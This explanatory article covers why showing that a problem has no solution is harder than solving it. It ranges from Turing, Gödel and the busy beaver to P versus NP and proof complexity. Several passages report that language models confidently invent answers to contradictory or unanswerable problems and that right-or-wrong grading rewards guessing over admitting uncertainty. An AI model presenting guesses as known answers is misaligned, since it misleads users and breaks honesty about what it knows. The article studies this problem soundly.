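# When recognizing that a problem cannot be solved is harder than solving it

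## What "cannot be solved" means, and three views of the asymmetry

A problem in mathematics or computer science is a task of finding an object that meets stated conditions, such as a number that satisfies an equation or a route through a maze. A solver can settle it by finding such an object or by showing that none exists. The second has often been much harder, and this difference in difficulty is the asymmetry. For example, geometers tried for some two thousand years to construct, with compass and straightedge, a square equal in area to a given circle. Their failures did not show that the construction was impossible, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved only in 1882.

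The question has mattered in practice since people began giving problems to language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. These models sometimes give a confident answer to a problem that has none. Computer scientists call a plausible but false statement presented as known a hallucination. They disagree about how much hallucination comes from the difficulty of proving a negative and how much from the way developers train and grade the models. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because people use "cannot be solved" for four different situations.

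### Four meanings of "cannot be solved"

In the plainest sense, a problem cannot be solved when it is clearly stated and no solution exists. In the game of 24, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach 24. Four ones cannot make 24, because the most they yield is 4. For less obvious sets of numbers, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, used a program to check every possible expression, with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. If no expression made 24, the set provably has no solution. The German mathematician David Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, held that a result of this kind fully settles a problem. He believed that every definite problem ends either in an answer or in a proof of impossibility and with it "the necessary failure of all attempts". He added that every mathematician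 shared this conviction but that nobody had yet proved it.

A question can also be ill-posed, meaning it has no definite answer as written. "A rectangle has a perimeter of 20; what is its area?" lacks information, since a 9 by 1 rectangle and a 5 by 5 one both fit. *TIPS* (2026), a paper on how language models handle such questions, calls a problem ill-posed if it has no valid answer or several plausible ones, and traces the idea to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. Hadamard also required that a small change in the data change the solution only slightly, which matters in physics but seldom comes up with language models. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics test for AI models, lists contradictions, missing assumptions and the lack of a unique answer as ways a question can be ill-posed.

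*FlowEdit* (2026) points out that a problem with conflicting conditions usually has several solutions, one for each set of conditions that fit together. For example, someone might ask for the perimeter of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 4 and an area of 15. These conditions conflict. Without the area, the perimeter is 14; without the side of 4, it is 16; and without the side of 3, it is 15.5. A solver that replies "unsolvable" is right about the question as written, but it could also have given the asker these answers.

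Whether a problem is ill-posed or has no solution can depend on how it is worded. "What is the area of the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 10?" is ill-posed because no such triangle exists, since the two short sides together are shorter than the long one. "Is there a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 10?" is a well-posed question, and the answer is no.

In mathematical logic, "unsolvable" usually means that no proof or no general method exists. For example, no single procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. This does not mean that any particular equation is hard to decide. Trying a few small values shows that x² + y² = 3 has no such solution. The impossibility arises only because the method must cover infinitely many equations. For a finite number of them, a list of the right answers would count as a method, even if nobody knew how to compile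 it. Similarly, Euclid's axiom of parallels cannot be proved from his other axioms, but that does not make it false. Hilbert cited the problem of proving it as an old one that had been rigorously solved, though in a sense its first investigators had not intended.

Lastly, a problem may be too hard for a particular solver with a given budget of time, memory or skill. Few people could find the two prime factors of 8,051 in their heads within a minute, but the factors exist (83 and 97), and a schoolchild with a pencil can check them. Peng and colleagues distinguish this case from problems that contradict themselves, treating whether a problem has a solution as independent of how hard it is for a given model. They report that existing models often mistake a contradiction for difficulty and invent an answer.

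### One example against all candidates

Do some of the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 add up to 9? They do, because 4 + 5 = 9. The pair 4 and 5 is a witness, an object that is enough by itself to show that the answer is yes. A sceptic only has to add the two numbers, and doesn't need to know how the solver found them. A witness need not be unique, so 3, 4 and 2 would also work.

If the target is now 30, one example would be enough to show that some selection of the numbers reaches it. The claim that no selection reaches 30 is about every selection, so no single selection can establish it. Each of the six numbers is either in or out, which gives 2⁶ = 64 selections, including the empty one. Finding that 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 rules out one of them and leaves 63.

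A solver could check all 64 selections, but a short argument also shows that none of them adds up to 30. The numbers are all nonnegative, so a selection that adds up to 30 cannot contain 34, and the other five numbers add up to only 26. This argument is a certificate of impossibility, a checkable object showing that no solution exists. It is hardly longer than the witness for 9. The asymmetry is therefore not automatic, because a solver can sometimes show that no candidate works without checking each one.

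How short the reason can be depends on the numbers. A total of 13 needs a slightly longer one. Again 34 is too large. A selection with 12 in it needs exactly 1 more, which is not on the list. Without 12, the remaining numbers 3, 4, 5 and 2 add up to 14, so the solver would have to leave out a 1, which is impossible for the same reason. Such gaps become hard to spot in a long list of large, irregular numbers, and every additional number doubles the count of selections. A list of 100 numbers has about 10³⁰ selections. In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short certificates that a machine can check quickly, and coNP is the class of problems whose no answers have such certificates.

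Finding a witness can also take many attempts. Only two of the 64 selections add up to 9, and a solver that tries them in an unlucky order will fail 62 times before finding one. Until then, its record for 9 looks the same as its record for 30. A failed search, meaning one that used up its budget without finding a solution, is therefore not a certificate of impossibility. The enumeration by Peng and colleagues can prove impossibility because it covered every expression.

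### Abstention, accuracy and calibration

A solver with neither a witness nor a certificate can still abstain, meaning it declines to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether language models abstain when they should, counts "I don't know", "I am not sure", and replies that point out what is wrong with the question as abstention. It does not count a reply that answers the question as written without enough of a caveat. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the research, distinguishes three grounds for abstaining: the question has no answer, the model has too little confidence in its own answer, or answering would go against human values. The third covers refusals of dangerous requests and is unrelated to whether a problem can be solved.

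The other two grounds need different replies. A solver that has tried and failed can truthfully say "I could not solve this", but "This has no solution" may still be false, because it is a claim about the problem rather than the solver. Peng and colleagues therefore train their models to label contradictory problems differently from problems beyond the model's capacity, and they penalize a model for labelling a solvable problem unsolvable.

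Tests of AI models differ in what they count as recognizing that a problem cannot be solved. Son and colleagues give credit on an ill-posed question only if the model diagnoses the flaw. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) made valid mechanics problems impossible by changing a value or an assumption, and they accept a bare "cannot solve" or a withheld answer. None of the eleven models that Son and colleagues tested reached an average of 50% on the ill-posed questions, while three recent models in Yang and Wang's study failed to reject a flawed problem in only 12 of 90 replies. These results are not directly comparable, because the studies used different rules for credit, different models and very different problems.

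Accuracy is the share of questions that a solver answers correctly, counted over either the whole test or only the questions the solver answered. Suppose a student faces ten questions, answers six correctly and leaves four blank. Her accuracy is 60% over the whole test and 100% over the questions she answered. A classmate who knows the same six answers guesses at the other four and gets one right. He scores 70% but gives three false answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nearly all of the ten prominent AI tests they examined give credit for a right answer and none for "I don't know", which favours the classmate.

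Calibration, a different virtue, is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with an example from the statistician Philip Dawid. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, on about 80% of the days when she gives 80%, and so on. Calibration does not require much knowledge. Where it rains one day in four, a forecaster who says 25% every morning is calibrated but of little use. Calibration is attractive for a solver because it allows answers between yes and no, such as a 90% chance that no solution exists.

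### Three views of the asymmetry

On the computational view, the asymmetry is a property of computation itself. A single witness can show that a solution exists, but showing that none exists requires ruling out every candidate, and no general procedure can do that for all problems. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to AI in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They prove that on some collections of basic arithmetic problems, an AI that always answers and accepts every equivalent wording of a problem will be wrong infinitely often, and that detecting its errors is strictly harder than solving the problems. An AI that accepts every equivalent wording and never errs must therefore be able to say "I don't know".

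The scoring view attributes the asymmetry to how developers train and test their models. Kalai and colleagues point out that under right-or-wrong grading, guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining, so a model optimized for such tests learns to guess. They say hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. A later model could, in their account, say "I don't know" even to a question that no computer could answer in a reasonable time.

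According to the evidence view, an honest solver doesn't need to prove that a problem is impossible, because it can report a failed search as evidence. The essay *Absence of Evidence* gives unicorns as an example. People have explored most of the world's land and would very probably have found unicorns if there were any, so not finding them is strong evidence that they don't exist. Similarly, a solver whose search would probably have found a solution if one existed can treat its failure as evidence that there is none, and state how sure it is.

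These views agree on some points. Kalai and colleagues accept that no AI can escape the limits of computation, and Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to say "I don't know". They disagree about where the false answers come from. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. That question isn't hard to compute, so the limits of computation don't explain the failure. It is still an open question how many false answers would disappear if graders stopped rewarding guesses. If the computational view is right, a better scoring rule would turn wrong answers on hard enough problems into abstentions, but it wouldn't make the solver any better at recognizing which problems have no solution.

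The computational and evidence views differ on how reliable a solver's "no" must be. Under the computational view, a solver must never give a wrong "no", so it needs a certificate for each one, and the theorems about what no procedure can do apply in full. The evidence view requires only an estimate, so an occasional wrong "no" is acceptable as long as the solver's error rate roughly matches the rate it reported.

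It is less clear that a solver can always have good grounds for an estimate. The argument about unicorns depends on knowing how likely the search was to succeed. A map of the explored regions gives a fair idea of this for large land animals, but there is no such map for a proof that might run to ten lines or ten thousand pages. Bastounis and colleagues show that, on their problems, no randomized check of the AI's answers can do better than a coin flip on every input. This result rules out a worst-case guarantee but still allows estimates that hold up on average over the problems a solver actually meets, which are the estimates the evidence view needs.

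## Why no general procedure can report that a proof does not exist

The strongest support for the computational view comes from results of the 1930s about the search for mathematical proofs. A machine can search for proofs only if the rules for writing them are exact. Logicians therefore study formal systems, which consist of a precise language, axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from earlier ones. A machine must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones, and a theorem is the last statement of a proof.

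### Listing every proof

In one small formal system, the statements are whole numbers and the only axiom is 1. One rule allows doubling any number already derived, and the other allows subtracting 3 from any derived number greater than 3. The list 1, 2, 4, 8, 5 is a proof of 5, because it doubles three times and then subtracts 3.

A machine can find every theorem of a formal system by going through every text that can be written in the system's symbols, shortest first, and printing the last line of each one that is a proof. It eventually prints 5 but never prints 3, and it never reaches a point where it can report that 3 will not appear. After a billion texts without a proof of 3, the search looks the same as it would if the shortest proof of 3 were very long.

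Someone who looks at the rules can see why 3 never appears. The starting number, 1, is not a multiple of 3, and neither doubling a number nor subtracting 3 from it can make it a multiple of 3 if it wasn't one already. This reasoning is a certificate of impossibility, but it didn't come from the listing. Peter Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a mechanical test of whether something is a proof, which well-made systems have, with a mechanical test of whether something is a theorem, which powerful systems usually lack.

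A question is semi-decidable if some procedure always confirms a yes but may run forever when the answer is no. It is decidable if some procedure always stops with the right answer. "Does this statement have a proof?" is semi-decidable in every formal system, because a procedure that lists all the proofs eventually reaches any proof that exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a question is decidable if one machine can list all the yes cases and another can list all the no cases, since every case eventually appears on one of the lists when both machines run. So if a system's theorems are not decidable, no procedure can list all the statements that have no proof.

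### Turing's argument

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Alan Turing (1936) showed that some semi-decidable questions are not decidable. He described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A finite table determines the machine's next move from its current state and the symbol in front of it. Turing argued that such machines can do any calculation that a person can do by following rules, and mathematicians still use them to define a procedure. He also designed a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine when given its table.

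Turing's machines were meant to print 0s and 1s forever, like the binary digits of a number, but some get stuck and print only finitely many. Suppose a tester could read any machine's table of instructions and always report correctly whether that machine gets stuck. Turing numbered the tables, so one could build another machine, H, that runs the tester on each table in order. H skips the machines that get stuck and simulates each of the others long enough to copy one digit. It copies the first digit of the first such machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. H never gets stuck, because the tester always gives a result and H simulates only machines that keep printing.

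But H also has a number, and it eventually reaches its own table. The tester has to report that H is good. If 99 good machines came before, H must write its 100th digit by copying the 100th digit that H prints. To find that digit, H imitates itself. The imitation reaches the same point and begins another imitation, so the digit never appears. H is therefore stuck, which contradicts the tester's report. Every part of H except the tester is easy to build, so the tester cannot exist. Turing knew a shorter proof but feared it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

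He then considered whether a machine will ever print a 0. Suppose a second tester could always determine this. From any machine, one could make a series of altered copies, the first replacing the first 0 with another symbol, the second replacing the first two 0s, and so on. A new machine could test these copies in turn and print a 0 if it found one that never prints a 0. If the second tester showed that the new machine never prints a 0, then every copy must print one, so the original must print 0s without end. The same method works for 1s, so the second tester could be used to identify the machines that get stuck, which no tester can do.

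This result is now better known as the undecidability of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Halting is semi-decidable, because anyone can run the program and say yes when it stops, but it is not decidable, so no procedure can list exactly the programs that run forever.

Turing's result also answered a question from Hilbert, who in the 1920s had asked for a procedure to decide whether any given formula of basic logic is provable. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* describes this decision problem as a successor to the tenth problem on Hilbert's 1900 list, about whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. For each machine, Turing wrote a formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A procedure of the kind Hilbert wanted would therefore do the second tester's work. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same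 conclusion shortly before by a different method. Since the listing already confirms every provable formula, no machine can confirm every unprovable one.

### Searching for a proof and a disproof together

A solver could also look for a disproof, which is a proof of the statement's negation. It lists theorems as before, compares each with both the statement and its negation, and stops at the first match. Turing used this method to compute digits, with one formula for "this digit is 1" and another for "this digit is 0".

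The double search always ends if the theory is complete, meaning that every statement in its language has a proof or a disproof. If the theory is also consistent, meaning that no statement has both, a disproof shows that no proof exists. Some useful theories are complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Mojżesz Presburger proved this in 1929 for the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and Alfred Tarski proved it for Euclidean geometry in a suitable logical language.

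For whole numbers with both addition and multiplication, the double search for a proof or a disproof can run forever. This follows from the halting problem, because this arithmetic can express "this machine never stops". If a formal system for it were complete and proved only true statements, the double search would determine whether any given machine stops. No procedure can do that for every machine, so a system that proves only true statements must leave some statements neither proved nor disproved.

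Kurt Gödel found this in 1931, five years before Turing's paper, and his proof produces a particular open sentence. He coded statements and proofs as numbers, which turns "this is a proof of that" into a fact of arithmetic. He then constructed a sentence G for which the system proves that G is true exactly when G has no proof in the system. If G had a proof, the system could check it by calculation and so prove that G has a proof, which is equivalent to the negation of G. The system would then contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof, which makes G true. To rule out a disproof as well, Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence.

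Adding G to the axioms settles G, but the enlarged system has another sentence it can neither prove nor disprove, and so does every further extension whose axioms a machine can recognize. Gödel's theorem concerns what follows from a particular set of axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it does not identify truths that nobody can ever prove.

For some statements, a report that neither a proof nor a disproof exists would itself solve the problem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and checking that number would disprove the conjecture. Anyone who knew that no disproof exists would therefore know the conjecture is true.

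### Strings that no system can prove complex

The American mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a similar limit in the 1970s. He measured the complexity of a string of 0s and 1s by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, and a short program that prints it proves this. To show that a string is complex, one has to rule out every short program, including those that have been running for a long time and might still print it.

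Suppose a formal system contained a proof that some string has a complexity of more than a million bits. A program could list the system's proofs until it found the first one of this kind, then print the string. The program would have to contain the system's axioms and rules, some instructions for searching and the number one million, which might take 10,000 bits in all. It would thus print, with 10,000 bits, a string that supposedly needs more than a million. The system would have proved a falsehood that a finite calculation can expose, so a consistent system strong enough to check calculations contains no such proof. Every such system has a complexity limit that it cannot prove any string exceeds.

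Complex strings are nevertheless common. Someone who tosses a coin two million times and writes down the results almost certainly has a string with a complexity of more than a million bits, because there are vastly more strings of that length than programs of up to a million bits. The system can prove that most such strings are this complex, but it cannot prove it of any particular one. The evidence view has an advantage here, since the coin-tosser can be almost sure of something the system cannot prove.

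### The busy beaver

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a game. Every Turing machine with n states and only the symbols 0 and 1 starts on a tape filled with 0s. Among the machines that eventually stop, the winner is the one that runs longest, and S(n) is the number of steps it takes. Radó also counted the 1s left on the tape.

A player who knew S(n) could treat a failed search as a proof, because any n-state machine that runs for more than S(n) steps never halts. No procedure can compute S(n) for every n, since such a procedure would solve the halting problem. The first four values of S(n) are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

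In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Their search took about ten days. Anyone can check the step count by running the machine, but proving that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping requires ruling out every one of them. Allen Brady, who had determined S(4), the maximum for four-state machines, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it.

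The proof came in 2024 from an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin had started two years earlier, and Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. A contributor known as mxdys completed it in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Five-state machines have about 16.7 trillion possible tables, but many are copies of one another with the states renamed, or differ only in entries that the machine never uses. Leaving out these duplicates reduces the number to 181,385,789, and the proof determines whether each remaining machine stops.

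| How the proof settles the machine | Number of machines |
|---|---|
| It stops, as running it shows | 48,379,894 |
| It repeats the same moves forever, in place or shifting along the tape | 126,994,099 |
| It can never leave a set of situations in which it keeps running | 6,011,759 |
| It behaves like another machine already shown to run forever | 24 |
| It runs forever, by a proof written for this machine alone | 13 |

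The machines that stop were easier to handle, because none of them runs longer than the record. For each of the other 133 million, the proof had to show that the machine never stops. Most of them fall into a loop. For each of about six million more, the proof uses a set of situations, each consisting of the machine's state, its position and the contents of its tape. The set includes the starting situation, no step leads out of it, and the machine doesn't stop in any of its situations. The numbers that are not multiples of 3 serve the same purpose in the small system above.

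No method of this kind can work for every machine, so the contributors kept writing new programs for new families of machines. Thirteen machines remained that none of the programs could decide. One of them, Skelet #1, starts looping only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

The proof came 35 years after the record partly because few people worked on the problem before 2022, so the delay is a poor measure of how much harder the proof was.

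With six states, the problem is still unsolved. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, or 608 if machines known to be equivalent count as one. AI systems have helped to settle many recent cases. In June 2025 mxdys set a new record with a machine that runs for more steps than a tower of eleven million 10s, each the exponent of the one below, before stopping. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that the record was broken again nine days later. No computer could run such a machine until it stops, so even showing that it stops takes a mathematical argument.

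Whether Antihydra, one of the undecided machines, ever stops depends on a sequence of whole numbers that starts at 8. Each number n is followed by 3n/2 if n is even and (3n − 1)/2 if n is odd, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers occur as randomly as heads and tails, the chance of this is less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million. Nobody has proved that it never happens, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that under bad models of this kind, a machine that provably runs forever was certain to stop. They expect that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), just as Brady expected that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5).

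### What the argument leaves open

Like the result about polynomial equations, Turing's theorem rules out a single method for infinitely many cases, but it does not rule out an answer in any particular case. For example, no procedure can compute the function S in general, yet the value of S(5) is now known. Turing's theorem therefore does not explain why someone has failed to settle a particular question.

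Gödel's theorem applies to individual statements, but only relative to a choice of axioms. Researchers have built a machine with 748 states that stops only if Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contradicts itself. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but the theory cannot prove that it does and so cannot prove the value of S(748). The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a machine with 372 states that runs forever, although Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove that it does.

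Stronger axioms can settle such cases. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a bulletin about a 192-state machine, found in November 2026 with the help of the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The machine stops only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. New Foundations cannot prove that the machine runs forever. But Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw had already proved the theory consistent, using assumptions from outside it, so mathematicians know that the machine never stops.

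The argument also depends on proofs having no length limit. There are only finitely many texts of up to a million symbols, so a machine can check them all and correctly report when none proves a given statement. The obstacle is then the time this takes, which complexity theory studies.

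## How long a proof that nothing exists can be

A machine can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most a million symbols by checking every text up to that length, but this would take far longer than the universe has existed. In a letter of March 1956, Kurt Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann whether a machine could do much better. The letter came to light only around 1989. In *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, Urquhart (2010) writes that Gödel's question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP, now the central problem of complexity theory.

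In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) imagined a machine that takes a formula of basic logic and a number n, and determines whether the formula has a proof of length n. He asked how quickly the machine's running time must grow with n. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, even though no procedure can decide provability in general. Mathematicians could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. Nobody knows whether a machine can be that fast.

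### Satisfiability, P, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists usually study Gödel's question through a simpler problem, satisfiability. A formula in this problem is a list of clauses, each made up of alternatives, such as "x or not y". The task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause has at least one true alternative. Setting both variables to true satisfies the clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "x or not y". Adding "not x or not y" makes the formula unsatisfiable, because the new clause rules out that assignment and each of the other three assignments already violates one of the first three clauses. In 3-SAT, a common version of the problem, each clause has at most three alternatives.

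P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The short certificates for yes answers in NP, and for no answers in coNP, must have polynomial length and be checkable in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is a certificate. Nobody knows whether satisfiability is also in coNP. A table of all assignments would show that a formula is unsatisfiable, but its length grows exponentially with the number of variables.

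Stephen Cook in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently, showed that any problem in NP can be translated into satisfiability in polynomial time. So if every unsatisfiable formula had a short certificate, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have one too, including the claim that no selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given total. A problem in NP is called NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in this way. Gödel's question is also NP-complete if the running time is measured against the permitted length of the proof.

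### Yes and no in the same running time

An algorithm that is guaranteed to handle every case does not need longer to compute a no than a yes. Suppose an algorithm outputs yes within n³ steps for every satisfiable formula of length n, and may do anything on the others. A solver can run it for n³ steps and, if it hasn't output yes by then, conclude that the formula is unsatisfiable. The same is true for a limit of 2ⁿ steps. The guarantee turns a failed search into a proof, just as knowing S(5) does for five-state Turing machines.

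The asymmetry therefore has two other sources. One is certificates, which let a second person confirm an answer without repeating the work. A satisfying assignment is a certificate for a yes, but the only evidence for a no may be a record of the whole computation. The other is incomplete search. Many practical programs start from a random assignment and keep changing a variable in some violated clause. They often find a solution quickly, but they aren't guaranteed to find one whenever it exists, so a failed search never proves that there is none.

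An algorithm discovered in October 2026 determines in a single run whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable or unsatisfiable. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic soon published its own refutation. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments. A count of zero means that the formula is unsatisfiable. The algorithm's running time is roughly 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent.

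*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) shows with a small example how one version of the algorithm avoids trying every assignment. Five of the eight assignments to x, y and z satisfy both "x or y" and "y or z". The clauses share y, so one cannot count the solutions of each separately and multiply. The algorithm replaces y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number, and the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the clauses no longer share a variable and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm uses this value and the line's slope, −2, to work back to the original formula at T = 0, where the count is 5.

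The discovery has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The discovery also does not refute a slightly weaker conjecture from 1990. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that this conjecture is equivalent to saying that 3-SAT has no algorithm with a running time of 2 to the power of n^0.99, or of n to any other fixed power below 1. They found that many results based on the refuted hypothesis still hold under the older conjecture with only a small loss.

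If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfiable or unsatisfiable. A solver could also find a solution in polynomial time by setting the first variable to true, checking whether the rest of the formula is still satisfiable, switching the variable to false if not, and continuing with the next variable. The asymmetry would vanish for every problem in NP, at least when measured in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow adds that one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, which is essentially what Gödel had in mind.

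P versus NP is still open. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved several famous problems in theoretical computer science, but none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs about an algebraic relative of the problem in November. Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics on 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

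Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The problem is an example of the asymmetry, because a single fast algorithm for satisfiability would show that P = NP, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP has to show that every efficient algorithm fails. A reader of Computational Complexity objected that this makes a proof hard but not hopeless. Proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every denser arrangement, and mathematicians eventually did it.

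### Short proofs of every tautology

A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology, so a proof of the negation shows that no assignment satisfies the formula. How long such a proof has to be depends on the rules for writing it. In 1979 Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system broadly, as any polynomial-time method of checking whether a given text proves a given formula, provided that every tautology has a proof and no other formula does. Truth tables and the usual textbook systems of logic both qualify.

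By the Cook–Reckhow theorem, NP = coNP exactly when some proof system has a polynomial-length proof of every tautology. Given such a system, every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate. Because satisfiability is NP-complete, every problem in NP then has short certificates for its "no" answers and is therefore in coNP. Swapping "yes" and "no" answers shows that every problem in coNP is also in NP, so the two classes are equal.

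For the other direction, suppose NP = coNP. Then every tautology has a short certificate that a machine can check quickly. Using these certificates as proofs gives a proof system of the required kind, even if they look nothing like ordinary mathematical arguments.

The theorem is about whether short proofs exist, not whether anyone can find them. As far as anyone knows, NP could equal coNP even if P differs from NP. Every impossible problem of this type would then have a short proof of impossibility, but a solver might need exponential time to find it. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is itself an open problem, because P = NP would make all three classes equal. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the October manuscripts, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and no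 title among them mentions NP versus coNP.

### Pigeons and holes

The Cook–Reckhow theorem suggests attacking the question one proof system at a time, by showing that each system lacks short proofs of some tautologies. Armin Haken achieved the first famous success in 1985, for resolution, a system whose only rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". In the unsatisfiable formula above, "x or y" and "not x or y" give "y", while "x or not y" and "not x or not y" give "not y". These contradict each other, which completes the proof.

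Haken studied the pigeonhole principle, the fact that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. A formula claiming that 11 pigeons can each have their own hole among 10 uses 110 variables, one for each statement of the form "this pigeon is in this hole". Eleven clauses require each pigeon to be in some hole, and 550 more forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable. Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof of unsatisfiability grows exponentially with the number of holes, although the formula itself grows only roughly as the cube of that number.

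This affects real solvers. The leading satisfiability programs learn new clauses from their dead ends, and when one finds that a formula has no solution, the record of its run amounts to a resolution proof. A program that reasons only in this way must therefore take exponential time to show that pigeonhole formulas have no solution, even though this is obvious to people.

But the difficulty depends on the rules of proof as much as on the problem. In 1976 Cook had already found polynomial-length proofs for the same formulas by adding one rule, which lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations. His proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole the removed pigeon left free. Ten pigeons would then have separate places in nine holes. The new variables describe this arrangement. After nine rounds, two pigeons are left with one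 hole, which is an immediate contradiction.

A long resolution proof is therefore no evidence that every proof must be long. Researchers have since proved lower bounds on proof length for several systems stronger than resolution, but to prove that NP and coNP differ, they would need such bounds for every possible proof system, including ones nobody has thought of.

### Proofs that fill hundreds of terabytes

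In a problem named after Issai Schur, one colours the numbers from 1 to n so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in the same colour. The numbers a and b may be equal. With two colours this is possible up to n = 4, for example with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue, but no such colouring exists for n = 5. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, so 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 cannot be red because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue because 2 + 3 = 5. If 1 is blue, the same argument applies with the colours exchanged.

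With five colours, the largest possible number is 160. A valid colouring of 1 to 160 takes fewer than 50 bytes to store. According to *Schur Number Five* (2017), the computer-generated proof that no colouring reaches 161 takes up more than two petabytes (two million gigabytes), even when compressed. The proof was checked by a program that had itself been proved correct.

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) solved a similar problem about the equation a² + b² = c². The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for solving it. One can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,824 with two colours so that no solution, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. The colouring fits in 978 bytes, at one bit per number. No such colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The computation took about two days on 800 processor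 cores, and the proof is almost 200 terabytes long, about 200 billion times the size of the colouring.

Checking such a proof also takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes producing a proof of this result again, in a million separate cases. The solving took 508 days of processor time, and the verified checker took 2,608. A proof system only has to allow checking in time polynomial in the length of the proof, so an enormous proof can meet this requirement and still take a very long time to check.

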